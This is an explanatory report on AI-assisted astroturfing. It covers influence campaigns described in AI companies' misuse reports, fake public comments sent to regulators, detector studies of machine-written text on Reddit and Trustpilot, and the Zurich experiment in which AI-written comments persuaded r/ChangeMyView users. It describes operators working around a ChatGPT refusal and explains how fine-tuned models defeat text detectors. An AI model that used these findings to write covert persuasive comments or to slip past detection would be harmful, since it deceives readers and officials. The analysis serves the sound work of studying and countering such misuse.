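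The accounts in several of these cases look cheap. High Five's TikTok commenters followed nobody and had posted no videos. In the campaign against Baloch, an account with a Korean name commented in Urdu, and accounts with Thai and Hebrew names commented in English. A reader might find these mismatches odd, but a supervisor tracking the comments in a spreadsheet would not notice them.

Language models make this problem worse. Marat Burkhard had to write 135 comments in each twelve-hour shift in St. Petersburg. A contractor can now produce that many with a few prompts, so a large number of comments is no longer evidence of much effort, let alone success.

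### Whether anyone checks the results

Operators in at least six of these cases used ChatGPT to draft or translate material for managers, colleagues or clients. OpenAI's descriptions show which metrics the documents included.

| Campaign | Activity in the documents | Results in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | Over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms | Under 150 posts with over 300 shares or comments; claims that critics had gone quiet |
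| Attacks on Baloch and *Reversed Front* | Timelines, platforms targeted, logging in to each account | None described |
| Defense of Rudnev | 20 posts a day from each account, with daily updates | None described |
| High Five | Five TikTok channels | Statistical analyses, contents not described |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | Building personas and keeping accounts alive | Plans to test which topics and formats reached people |
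| Russian operation in Latin America ("Dark Clark") | Running a think tank, planting stories | News coverage and a politician's response |

The Rudnev case best fits the idea of payment for volume, because the instructions set a quota. The performance review from the campaign against Baloch also fits. It was detailed enough to include checking that each account still worked, and its steps closely matched the behavior OpenAI saw online. The clerks in Zhanggong documented their work for much the same reason.

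The Chinese police reports are harder to interpret. Fewer than 3 posts in 1,000 passed 300 shares or comments. If superiors cared only about volume, the user would have had no reason to record this. Perhaps somebody had asked about engagement, or the user was proud of the 150 that did. The operators also seem to have replaced their hashtag against Takaichi with a more idiomatic Japanese version, and a team with only a quota to fill might not have bothered.

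"Data Center Bandwagon" is better evidence that some contractors care about reach. Its report on Facebook discussed groups, recommendations and paid advertising, and proposed repeatedly testing different topics and audiences. Keeping accounts alive would save a contractor money under any contract, but testing what people respond to makes sense only if somebody wants a response. However, a contractor might also include such plans in a report to sound professional.

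The idea that operators are paid for volume fits "Dark Clark" least well. Its operators, who were in Russia, mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, in which they boasted about results. According to Bot Mutiny, the operators said they had used a fake email address to pose as education officials in Lima and had told schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to refer to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. NPR notes that a Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and that a Polish article about it led a far-right member of the European Parliament to call for an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the operation 5, the highest rating it has given so far.

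The same operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned that their claims "cannot be taken at face value". This suggests that their superior wanted results but could not easily check them, which would give the operators a reason to exaggerate. Operators who are paid by the post can earn more by posting more, so they have less need to exaggerate their results.

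So the evidence supports a broader version of the idea, in which operators are rewarded for whatever looks good in a report, sometimes volume and sometimes influence, real or invented. This is still an inference, because none of the company reports covers how anyone was paid, and staff in honest offices also write performance reviews. Low engagement has other explanations too. The campaign against Baloch seems to have been new when OpenAI interrupted it, and platforms may delete comments before readers see them. A client might also know that most comments fail and keep buying them because they are cheap.

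Governments' continued spending on comments is weak evidence that comments work if superiors can't check the results. Several layers of people may be unable to check. In "Data Center Bandwagon", a company's employees reported on work for provincial governments, whose officials probably had their own superiors to impress.

### What the AI companies cannot see

An AI company sees only what operators do with its own models. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that also made videos with other companies' AI tools. Operators who use open models may never appear in an AI company's reports unless they also use that company's models, as the Chinese police user did when asking ChatGPT to edit paperwork.

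That habit probably skews the evidence toward careless operators. Linvill told NPR that the Russian "underlings" had used AI to do less work, and that it had helped get them caught. A more careful contractor would write the memos by hand, or at least use a different model. An abusive user's individual requests may also look innocent. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts a meaningful share of the activity in a "gray zone", where requests such as translating a text could be harmless or abusive.

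The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity the company has found. This selection is sensible for warning people about new methods, but it means the published cases can't show which governments comment most or what share of campaigns fail.

Schneier on Security's *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (2025) reproduces outside researchers' findings about more than 50 fake X profiles that urged Iranians to revolt. The profiles' activity appeared to be at least partly coordinated with Israel's military campaign in June 2025. Real users seemed to engage little, although some posts reached tens of thousands of views after the operators shared them in large X communities.

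Clients who pay real people are even harder for an AI company to spot. *Obsolete* reports that Build American AI, a group that does not disclose its donors, offered the journalist Taylor Lorenz money to promote a message about the dangers of Chinese AI. She reported the offer in *WIRED* instead. If she had accepted, she would have shared the message with her existing followers under her own name, without needing a chatbot to write it.

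## Automated comments sent to governments

Hardly anyone read the comments in most of the campaigns OpenAI found. Comments sent to a government are more likely to be read, because agencies that write rules usually have to invite the public's views and consider them. The audience is also much smaller than the one a marketer has to persuade. A company that wants to stop a local rule may only have to persuade a majority of a board with a dozen members.

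These comments also cost less to submit than forum comments. A typical consultation website has a text box and a submit button, and the agency seldom checks who is writing. The operator needs names to sign the comments with, but doesn't need accounts with karma, which were the largest expense in the estimate for a forum campaign.

American federal agencies have to consider the arguments in comments, but the law doesn't require them to consider how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that large totals still draw attention to a proposal and give a rough measure of support. They add that few proposals attract 100,000 comments, so one that does can make news.

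Until September 2026, anyone could inflate these totals with a single comment. The form on Regulations.gov, the main federal comment website, asked people who attached a file how many others they represented, and it accepted any number up to 999,999. In a test described in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) raised one proposal's count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, when the true number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site has since removed the question.

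### The net neutrality comments of 2017

The best-known case of mass fake comments came before operators had useful language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies for faster service. The proposal received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

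Broadband for America, an industry group whose members included AT&T and Comcast, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that submitted 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). That is about 49 cents per comment. At the prices in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, a small language model could now write 8.5 million different comments for about $2,800.

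The group had hired six lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketers. They were supposed to recruit people to the campaign with gift cards and sweepstakes. Nearly all of them made up people's responses instead, according to the Attorney General's report, which Common Dreams (2021) quotes. Clients who pay political contractors by the comment also risk getting made-up comments. But the fakes may have served the industry's purpose. The report said many of them gave the FCC "cover" for the repeal, which is a weaker claim than saying they caused it. The FCC approved the repeal by 3 votes to 2.

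A single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million fake comments in favor of net neutrality, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. An earlier tally had found only about 5 million comments in favor, so even counting the comments on each side was difficult.

Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, and Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) describes further fines two years later. The broadband companies were not penalized. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that they had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had not broken New York law, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). Most of the loss from exposure in the expected-gain formula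 therefore fell on the contractors, so a client in the broadband companies' position has little reason to ask how a contractor gets its comments.

### Tests with machine-written messages

Many of the fake FCC comments were easy to identify afterward because software had made them by swapping synonyms. If a sentence has eight parts and each part has three possible wordings, the software can produce 3⁸, or 6,561, versions, but they all share one structure. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, tested whether a language model would remove this weakness.

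For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss chose a federal consultation on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Like several earlier state plans, it included work requirements. He took the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained it further on comments about those earlier plans. He read 2,082 of its comments and kept 1,001, or 48 percent. Musser later estimated that a model begins to save money when 25 percent of its output is usable.

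Weiss's software submitted the 1,001 comments over four days, and they made up 55 percent of the 1,810 comments in the consultation. The website seems to have blocked his computer after 897, but the rest still got through. He later told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them. When he showed a sample of real and generated comments to 108 people who had passed a screening test, they classified 49.63 percent correctly, about the same as guessing. However, he had picked the most coherent comments, and the people judging them were online survey workers, not officials.

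Some of the generated comments described invented experiences. One supposed writer claimed to have been a social worker in Idaho for over 35 years. Even an agency that ignores the number of comments and considers only their substance may treat such a story as evidence, so one believable false story might influence it more than a thousand identical letters. Weiss notes that Medicaid law required the agency to reject the plan if comments gave relevant evidence that it would not serve the program's objectives.

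Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell, ran a similar test on elected officials in 2020. Students wrote letters from the left and the right on six issues, including gun control, taxes and education, and the researchers had GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, write more, using the students' letters as prompts. The researchers sent both kinds to more than 7,100 state legislators, who answered 17.3 percent of the human letters and 15.4 percent of the machine-written ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. In a summary for Brookings, the researchers wrote that reply rates did not differ on three of the issues.

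If legislators had recognized the machine-written letters, they would presumably have answered far fewer of them. But reply rates are indirect evidence, since most letters of both kinds got no answer and an office may reply to a letter it finds suspicious. The experiment also doesn't show whether any letter affected a vote. Language models have improved greatly since 2020, so legislators today would probably find machine-written letters even harder to recognize.

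### A vote on gas heaters in Southern California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Agenda items typically drew fewer than ten comments, but more than 20,000 comments opposed these rules.

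The comments came through CiviClick, a company that sells software for contacting officials. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. The *Los Angeles Times* learned this from public records, and Government Technology republished its article as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The headline describes the comments as AI-generated, but according to the article, it isn't clear how the campaign used AI.

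CiviClick has advertised itself as an "AI-powered" platform. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages, according to Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, told Takemura he was highly skeptical of the denial. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter, but the sponsor of a California bill has described the messages as 20,000 comments "generated by AI".

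It is also unclear how many of the named senders had agreed to send anything. Agency staff contacted 172 of them, and only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a comment, and three knew nothing about the one sent in their name. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorized comments could be from about 15 to 95 percent. The five may not be representative, because people who discover that someone has used their name have more reason to reply. The agency said it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

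Staff also found an email thanking the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. The error suggests that nobody read the email carefully before it was sent, though a person could have made it as easily as a model. Staff also found several messages that appeared to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address, which could be innocent if the platform sends messages on behalf of its users.

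The organizers describe an ordinary, well-run lobbying campaign. In *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns & Elections, Klink said they had needed "real emails from real voters". Clevinger said CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people from its database. When the agency amended the rules halfway through, the company contacted people again and got three times as many emails as in the first round. If all 20,000 messages came from different people, about 4 percent of those contacted took part. Clevinger also said the messages were personalized, unlike the form letters that most platforms send. According to the company's Product Hunt profile, *CiviClick AI*, participants in its campaigns review information about a policy and enter their own contact details.

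If that is what happened, the three people who denied sending comments may have forgotten doing so. CiviClick could answer much of the criticism by showing when and how each person agreed. Klink did not tell the *Times* who had paid for the campaign. Southern California Gas opposed the rules, and its parent company is a client of the lobbying firm where Klink is a partner. That does not show that the gas company paid.

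Agency insiders told the *Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference". But he and Clevinger were advertising their services, and the environmental groups that blame the emails want officials to investigate and the board to reconsider.

The board had other reasons to vote no. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, by Klink's count. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, many of them worried about costs. A federal prosecutor had also warned the board that he would challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A tie would not have passed the rules, so the emails were decisive only if they changed the votes of at least two members, and nobody has shown that they did.

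### Stolen names in 2026

The evidence of stolen names is stronger in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the air district was also considering limits on gas water heaters. A watchdog group obtained 85 emails that the company Speak4 had sent to board members for a business-backed coalition. The *San Francisco Chronicle* confirmed that at least 10 of them used people's names without their consent, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). One of those people said his letter "was forged". Speak4 advertises AI features, but as with CiviClick, that doesn't show that a model wrote the emails.

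District staff recommended a year's delay that spring. In *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, Green (2026) reports that Chevron gave about $150,000 to the Bay Area Council, the business group behind the coalition, in the second quarter of 2026. The donation is poor evidence that Chevron paid for the emails, because the *Chronicle* had exposed them by the end of March.

Opponents of a Washington State income tax on millionaires called it the "most unpopular bill in state history", pointing to more than 60,000 people who had signed in against it on the legislature's website, according to GeekWire. The chair of the House Finance Committee then said an initial review had found over 19,000 duplicates, the Everett Post reported. The list of opponents included the names of dozens of leaders of unions that supported the tax, and of a state senator who appeared twice. Wilson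 (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, wrote that an AI-backed system appeared to be responsible. The sign-in page has a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots. But signing in only adds a name to a list for or against a bill, so whoever did it did not need a language model to write comments.

It is also unclear who submitted the fake sign-ins. Unmitigated Risk's blog post *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026) disputes that the tax's opponents were cheating. The legislature passed the tax anyway, according to OPB's *Winners, losers and takeaways from Washington’s legislative session* (2026). The fakes may even have hurt the opposition by giving the tax's supporters a reason to dismiss the people who really had signed in against it.

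Federal consultations also receive fake comments. Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a proposed rule on 401(k) retirement accounts and found some under the names of dead people, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). The names prove that those comments are fake, but not what software wrote them.

### AI help for real citizens

AI can also help people take part in consultations they would otherwise find too difficult. Proposed rules are long and technical, and companies can pay lawyers and consultants to respond to them. *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and public participation, notes that AI tools help individuals draft comments and prepare testimony, and may be especially valuable to people with disabilities.

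The analysis also describes Objector, a British service that searches planning applications for possible grounds for objection and writes letters based on planning policy. A couple in Kent designed it after spending, by their own estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a plan to turn a nearby building into a mosque. A resident who signs one of its letters is stating a real opinion, and the letter may be more useful to officials than a form letter if it explains how the plan would affect that resident.

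Critics worry that such tools will overwhelm planning offices with objections. The concern is reasonable, because officials have to read a letter whether or not its author is sincere. An office could manage the workload by grouping similar arguments and answering each one once, but this would not help a person whose name was put on a letter they disagree with.

Consent is therefore a better test than authorship. An AI detector would flag an honest letter that a model wrote and a resident approved, but pass a handwritten one with a stolen signature. The California bill, as amended in early June 2026, excluded AI systems from the definition of a "person" who may take part in government proceedings, and let agencies use AI detection tools. Two civil liberties groups objected that it would create barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. The committee proposed protecting people's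 right to use AI for their own comments, and making it unlawful to claim falsely that a real person had taken part.

Some cases would still be hard to judge. For example, someone might click a button labelled "keep energy bills low", and software might then send a detailed letter in their name about a rule they have never heard of. They may not have agreed to send that letter, even though they clicked the button.

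Officials can sometimes find out whether the named sender really wrote a comment by writing back. In 2025, two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. This works when there are only a few letters to answer, but the air district in Los Angeles wrote to 172 people and learned almost nothing about the other 20,000 comments.

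## How much automated promotion and propaganda has been found

Nobody knows how much astroturfing people now do with language models. The available figures come from platforms that report what they remove, researchers who run detectors over public posts, and investigators who expose particular networks.

Suppose the mattress company posts 1,000 automated comments on Reddit, and moderators and software remove 600. Reddit's spam total will include those 600, but it also includes scam links that have nothing to do with language models. A detector run on the comments that remain might flag 100 of the company's 400, along with a complaint that a real tenant edited with a chatbot. An investigator who traced the accounts could count all 1,000 and show that the customers were fake, but probably no one will investigate a mattress company.

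### What Reddit removes

Reddit announced in July 2026 that its automated systems had caught 25,000 "spammy posts and comments" a day in the first quarter, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Users' exposure to spam was 20 percent lower than a year earlier. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, took the figures as a sign that inauthentic activity had increased significantly, but Reddit said it was detecting more spam mainly because its tools had improved.

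The number of detections can't settle this, because it depends on two unknowns:

spam caught = spam posted × share caught

If detections double, spammers may be posting twice as much, or Reddit may be catching 60 percent of spam instead of 30. The fall in exposure supports Reddit's explanation, since users would normally see more spam if spammers posted more and the tools stayed the same. But Reddit can presumably measure exposure only to spam it has recognized, so a planted comment that everyone still takes for a customer's opinion would not count.

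Reddit says it blocks 23 million spam views a day. PPC Land explains that this figure refers to content users would have seen if Reddit had not intercepted it, so the number has to be an estimate. Fake accounts actually cast the roughly 2 million votes a day that Reddit removes from its public tallies, about 80 for each of the 25,000 posts and comments. Votes are probably easier to catch in bulk than text, but the ratio fits the earlier point that operators with plenty of text still need upvotes.

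Reddit users shared more than 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, or about 12 million a day, so 25,000 a day is about 0.2 percent of the total. Moderators and staff removed over 150 million posts and comments in the same half-year, for all reasons, or more than 800,000 a day. The 25,000 can therefore be only a small part of what Reddit takes down. None of these totals separates machine-written advertisements from the rest.

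Volunteer moderators make about half of all removals, so the totals also depend on who moderates. A company that moderates its own subreddit, for example, is unlikely to remove its own advertisements. According to The Star, Shanzila Ahmed of the agency ReachLLM said that some customers in niche industries had created and moderated their own subreddits, which helped them get cited by AI tools.

### A detector run over 9 million comments

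La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, measured machine-generated text that was still public. They chose 51 subreddits from the 1,000 with the most subscribers and collected 38.1 million comments from January 2022 to December 2024.

Their detector, Fast-DetectGPT, uses a small language model to judge how predictable each word of a comment is. Suppose a comment begins "I slept like a", and the model gives "baby" a probability of 60 percent, "rock" 30 percent and "stone" 10 percent. The detector takes the logarithm of the probability of the word that actually follows. It then subtracts the average it would expect if the model had drawn the word at random in those proportions. "Baby" comes out 0.39 above the average and "stone" 1.40 below it. For the whole comment:

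score = (sum of actual log-probabilities − sum of expected log-probabilities) ÷ √(sum of the variances)

Language models choose likely words more consistently than people do, so their text tends to score higher.

La Cava and colleagues flagged a comment only if the detector gave at least a 99 percent probability that a machine had written it. They skipped comments under 250 tokens (somewhat less than 200 words) because detectors are less reliable on short texts. Skipping these left 9.0 million comments, 24 percent of the original collection. They tested 2.1 million posts the same way. The table shows the highest share they found in any one subreddit.

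| Type of community | Comments, highest month | Posts, highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 6.33% (r/askscience, July 2023) | 6.00% (r/CryptoCurrency, third quarter of 2023) |
| Social support | 7.69% (r/malefashionadvice, July 2023) | 4.16% (r/tifu, second quarter of 2024) |
| Discussion | 1.28% (r/politics, September 2023) | 3.45% (r/changemyview, third quarter of 2024) |
| Identity | 8.46% (r/teenagers, February 2023) | 7.53% (r/socialism, fourth quarter of 2022) |
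| Casual chat | 3.13% (r/funny, May 2023) | 3.30% (r/CasualConversation, third quarter of 2024) |

Most months were lower than these peaks. La Cava and colleagues don't give an overall share, but their tables put an upper limit on it. The flagged share never passed 1.28 percent in any discussion subreddit, so the detector flagged at most about 18,600 of the 1.45 million discussion comments. Discussion comments made up 21 percent of all flagged comments, so the total was at most about 89,000, or just under 1 percent of the comments tested.

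A looser threshold of 95 percent doubles the estimate. La Cava and colleagues also cite a study by Sun et al. that used a different type of detector. It classified about 2.5 percent of 982,000 Reddit posts as AI-generated, compared with roughly 40 percent of articles on Medium and Quora.

La Cava and colleagues think r/politics had a low share of machine-generated text because people go to such forums to express their own views and so have less use for a chatbot. Even a small amount of automated propaganda could have influenced discussion, though, because a post can set the subject for hundreds of replies, and all the discussion communities had more machine-generated text in their posts than in their comments.

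Some of the highest figures are doubtful. The figure for r/socialism peaked in a quarter when ChatGPT was available for only one month. In r/teenagers, the detector flagged comments posted before ChatGPT came out, many of them repetitive and unpunctuated. La Cava and colleagues attribute these to older text-generating software. But repetitive text is predictable even when a person writes it, and teenagers may have typed some of these comments.

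The minimum length is a bigger problem for measuring astroturfing. The comments that the Philippine operation High Five generated with ChatGPT were typically no more than ten words long, so a study like this would have excluded practically all of them. It would also have excluded a two-sentence reply recommending a mattress.

Many of the flagged comments probably had nothing to do with astroturfing. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into r/askscience may only want to look clever. About 2 percent of active users wrote all the flagged comments, which generally made up 10 to 40 percent of what each of them posted. If a model wrote everything an account posted, that share should be higher, unless the detector missed most of its comments. These accounts therefore look more like people who sometimes use a chatbot.

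Other redditors did not seem to mind machine-written comments. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of machine-written and human comments in 102 cases, each covering one subreddit in one month. They found no consistent difference in 76 cases, and the machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26. They did not adjust for the topic or the author's popularity, and machine-written posts, unlike comments, tended to score lower where there was a difference. Still, an operator who can write long comments has little reason to fear that readers will downvote them for sounding machine-written.

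### Newer figures from Reddit

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, used the same detector on data up to November 2025. They asked whether people had stopped asking for advice on Reddit, and whether machine-written posts might be hiding a decline. They compared advice forums such as r/personalfinance with hobby forums such as r/knitting, before ChatGPT's release and in 2024–25. They tracked each forum's average score rather than labeling individual posts, so any constant bias in the detector canceled out.

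Scores in 2024–25 were almost identical to those from before ChatGPT. Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that the machine-written share of posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice forums than in hobby forums. They found no extra rise for comments. However, these figures only compare the two groups, so they would miss any comments that marketers planted in equal numbers in both, for example in r/personalfinance and the hobby forum r/knives.

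The result for comments is also weaker than it looks. To test the detector, Ibrahim and Zaki had four language models reply to real Reddit posts, much as an automated commenting service does. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.79 on GPT-4o's replies but only 0.55 to 0.66 on the other three models' replies. A second detector, Binoculars, scored 0.94 on GPT-4o's replies and 0.70 on those by GLM-5.2, a model from 2026. La Cava and colleagues tested longer comments, which are easier to judge, but they probably still missed many machine-written ones.

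### How detectors and people do on realistic posts

Dawkins and colleagues tested detectors on tweets about contested political topics. Half the tweets were written by humans and half by machines, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. They first tried the easiest case, in which a detector was trained on examples from the same model it had to detect. It was right 99.9 percent of the time with tweets from ordinary GPT-4o, but only 71.6 percent of the time when GPT-4o had been fine-tuned on real tweets.

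Platforms and researchers rarely have examples of text from an operator's private model, because the operator has no reason to share it. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was 94.5 percent accurate on text from ordinary GPT-4o but 49.4 percent accurate on text from the fine-tuned version. None of the four ready-made detectors exceeded 61 percent on any fine-tuned model. Training a detector on text from closely related models helped somewhat, but much less than training it on text from the model it had to detect.

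Human judges were right about 61 percent of the time on tweets by ordinary GPT-4o, compared with the 54 percent reported earlier for the fine-tuned model. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) similarly found that neither people nor machines could tell fake product reviews from real ones.

Tweets are especially hard for detectors to classify, and Dawkins and colleagues expect detectors to do better on sites with longer posts, such as Reddit. But detectors are more likely to catch someone who pastes in a chatbot's standard prose than a contractor who takes more care with the text, so counts based on them probably understate professional campaigns more than casual use.

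### Why most flagged comments can be human

Detectors also accuse people of using AI when they haven't. Even a low rate of such errors can distort a count, because there are so many more human comments to get wrong. Suppose that 1 percent of a million comments are machine-written, and that a detector catches 80 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the human ones:

machine-written comments flagged = 10,000 × 80% = 8,000

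human comments flagged = 990,000 × 1% = 9,900

Of the 17,900 flagged comments, 55 percent were written by humans. If one in ten of the machine-written comments is astroturfing, about 800 of the flagged comments are planted. A moderator who banned everyone flagged would then ban more than 20 other people for each planted comment.

Anyone who just counted the flags would also put the machine-written share at 1.8 percent, almost twice the true figure. A researcher who knows how often the detector errs can correct for this:

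true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

With the right rates, this gives an estimate of 1 percent. But if the researcher assumes a false-flag rate of 0.5 percent when the real rate is 1 percent, the estimate is 1.6 percent. When machine-written text is rare, a small mistake about the detector's error rates affects the estimate more than the size of the sample does.

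A false-flag rate of 1 percent could account for every comment La Cava and colleagues flagged, which is a serious concern for their results. The best evidence against this is that, except in r/teenagers, they first measured an increase in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The strict threshold therefore seems to have kept false flags well below 1 percent in most subreddits.

Less careful use of a detector can easily produce errors on that scale. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that an old OpenAI detector, built for GPT-2, flagged 1.7 percent of 59,947 Reddit posts as AI-generated. The rate was 1.9 percent for writers who were probably autistic and 1.5 percent for other redditors. Some of the flagged posts may have come from a model. Ibrahim and Zaki also cite evidence that detectors are biased against people who are not native English speakers.

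Judging whole accounts reduces random errors. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a system that scores all of an account's tweets and then uses the average, the spread and the share of high scores, among other features. In the Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView, each account posted about 52 comments. With the error rates from the example above, a detector would flag about 42 comments from a fully automated account of that size, but on average half a comment from a human one. The gap would be smaller in practice, because if the detector mislabels one comment because of the writer's style, it will probably mislabel others by the same person. The method also doesn't help with an account that has posted only twice.

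### Reviews on Trustpilot

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for signs of AI use without relying on detectors. They compared reviews on the site Trustpilot from the week before and the week after each of ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI cut its prices or released a model. About 2.8 million of the 13.8 million reviews in the full collection fell in those weeks. Trustpilot marks reviews as verified if it can link them to a confirmed transaction or experience. If people use new models to write fake reviews, the unverified reviews should change more than the verified ones.

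Unverified reviews on Trustpilot became slightly more negative relative to verified ones. Their average rating fell by 0.017 stars, and the share with one star rose by about a third of a percentage point. Most of this change came from new models and little from price cuts. Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies were using AI to attack competitors. Such attacks seem to be rare on Amazon, but an unverified reviewer on Trustpilot can post one without buying the competitor's product. Lerman and colleagues also acknowledge that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise than fake criticism, which would leave more of the attacks visible.

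This interpretation warrants caution. The researchers found bursts of reviews after new models came out, but no significant change in the overall number of reviews or in how similar the texts were, although they had expected AI to make reviews more alike. Two of the ten dates concerned only OpenAI's "realtime" models, which are made for live conversation and would be an odd choice for writing reviews.

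The study can't show what share of reviews are machine-written, because someone who posted the same number of AI-written reviews before and after a release would not affect the comparison. Trustpilot reports removing about 6 percent of reviews as fake, but that includes fakes that people wrote by hand.

Comparable figures for X are harder to get. La Cava and colleagues write that measuring machine-generated text there would require detectors designed for short posts. Ready-made detectors did poorly on tweets from fine-tuned models, so any precise percentage for X is suspect.

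### What exposed networks add

Investigators can use evidence that isn't available to a detector, such as accounts acting together or an operator's instructions to ChatGPT. Their counts are therefore the most convincing evidence of deception, but they are small, and their total would mostly reflect how many investigations companies chose to publish.

The two largest totals in this field, for the fake net neutrality comments and the Chinese government's posts, came from unusual access to records. Neither campaign needed a language model, and a detector of automated text would not have helped find the Chinese posts, because people wrote them.

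### The total scale

The detector studies suggest that language models wrote about 1 or 2 percent of the longer comments in large subreddits up to the end of 2024. One percent of all 12 million daily posts and comments on Reddit would be 120,000 a day, but this extrapolation is very rough because nobody has measured the short comments that make up most of the site. The 2025 data show no sudden jump, though the detectors may be missing text from the newest models, and 2026 could be different.

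On the parts of Reddit that researchers have tested, most of the text still appears to come from people. The figures above don't support the "dead internet theory", the idea that automated systems already produce much of what people see online. Lerman and colleagues also say the theory lacks rigorous evidence.

Nobody yet knows what share of the machine-written comments are planted. If the share were one in ten, Reddit would receive 12,000 planted comments a day, or 0.1 percent of everything its users post. A detector with a 1 percent false-flag rate could not measure anything that rare. Cost doesn't rule out that many either, because at the earlier estimate of 40 cents a comment, all 12,000 would cost less than $5,000 a day.

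Even if planted comments are a small share of the whole site, they could also be a much larger share of the threads where people ask what to buy, because that is where they are worth most to sellers. None of these studies measured, for example, what share of mattress recommendations are fake.

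## Whether automated comments change political opinions

Language models seem to write only a small share of what people read on forums, but a few comments could matter if each changed several minds. A comment might do this by making a good argument, or by making an opinion look more popular than it is. Most research is about arguments, and most of it tests chatbots that talk with one person at a time.

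### The Zurich experiment

The University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView, which ran from November 2024 to March 2025, is the closest thing to a field test of automated political comments. In this subreddit of almost 4 million members, people post an opinion and award a delta to any reply that makes them reconsider it. Deltas are public, so the researchers could count how often their comments changed someone's view without surveying anyone.

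Their software first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, because the training data for some of the models ended that year. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, they also saw guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from up to 100 of the person's recent posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

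In each case a model picked the best of 16 drafts, a researcher checked it for harmful content, and it was posted after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours.

The team replied to 1,061 posts but left out those that later disappeared from the forum, which reduced the sample to 478. *Can AI Change Your View?* gives these results:

| | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
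| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

Personalization made no clear difference. The model fine-tuned to match the forum's style earned deltas only about half as often as the others. That could be a problem for operators, who want comments that both blend in and persuade. But the gap may partly reflect differences between models, because the generic and personalized conditions did not use only GPT-4o.

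The accounts collected over 10,000 karma in total, or about 300 each. An operator could therefore build up an account's reputation over a few months instead of buying an established account.

### What the deltas show

The human and AI rates are harder to compare than the table suggests. One reason is that people on r/ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments and expect to read them, unlike most people who come across a political comment.

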